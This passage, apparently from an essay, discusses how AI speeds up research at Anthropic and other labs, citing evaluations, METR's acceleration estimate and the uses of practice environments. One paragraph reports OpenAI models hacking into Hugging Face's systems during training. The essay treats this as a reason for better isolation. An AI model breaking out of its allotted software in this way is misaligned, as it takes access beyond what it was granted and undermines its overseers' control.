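TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, and Anthropic says people are still clearly better at it. Anthropic's evidence on related decisions is mixed. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Claude Mythos Preview made a better suggestion than the person 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. Since the person had chosen badly in every case, this doesn't mean the model has better judgement overall.

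Anthropic has also built a test called TASTE (unrelated to TasteVal), in which a model picks the better of two proposals for safety research. Human researchers agree with the test's answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest effort setting, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but people disagree enough about which research is good that it's hard to train a model on their opinions or build a grader for research quality.

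#### How much faster research has become

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. In September, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost none in January, and collaborates on about 90% of staff's work, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, and they show how work is divided rather than how much faster it gets done.

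The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed directly by spending 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and talking to staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before. Amodei had put the effect of coding models at 15 to 20% in the interview early in the year.

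Staff who used the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, but both numbers could also be roughly right. If AI makes nine tenths of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes only about 5.7 times as fast. Researchers also have to wait for training runs to finish.

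METR's estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap. He also said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

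The plan to automate research first looks much less far-fetched than it did when Patel dismissed it. AI already speeds up the work of people who might solve continual learning, and it can do so without learning like a child. But no one has yet shown that automated researchers will solve the problem by themselves.

Office skills can bring in revenue to pay for research computing, even though, as Patel objected, an automated researcher doesn't need to make slides. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic has to commit to data centres a year or two ahead, and that it could go bankrupt if revenue arrived even a year later than planned. A lab that expected automated research to be very important could therefore buy slide-making tasks to help fund it, though no lab has given this as its reason. Environments for AI research itself are harder for outsiders to see, because labs have the expertise to build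 those themselves.

### Practice that harms nobody

Some environments would be useful no matter how well models learned. Real shops block mass practice on their checkout pages, and a model that is still learning might delete a company's real customer database. If it practices on a copy, its mistakes waste only computing time. This explanation comes mostly from outsiders such as Patel, but the need for such copies is hard to dispute.

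Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. However they did it, a lab evidently can't count on its models to stay within the software it gives them. That is a reason to build better-isolated environments and not to assume that practice before release is safe.

Wanting safe practice is weak evidence of how well a lab expects its models to generalise. A hospital may have a trainee surgeon practise on a simulator even if the trainee learns extremely fast, because the first few attempts are the dangerous ones. If labs do want safe practice, they should buy environments for software where mistakes are expensive or irreversible, such as banking or medical records, before environments for software where users can undo them. Too little is public about labs' purchases to check whether they do.

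Environments also supply worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that fine-tuning is more practical than RL when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. These examples partly make up for the customer data that labs can't use under their business terms. Asked how much customers were collecting examples versus doing RL, one founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer". Vendors often can't tell which of the two a customer intends, which is a good reason to be careful with their accounts of what labs are thinking.

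The same environments also serve as tests, and better learning on the job would increase the need for testing. A company that updated its model every day would want to test each new version on the same tasks before releasing it to customers, much as Cursor does with Composer every few hours. It would also need repeatable tasks to check whether the model had learned anything. A lab that had bought a copy of an expense program for practice could use it for both purposes for years after the model no longer needed to practise in it.
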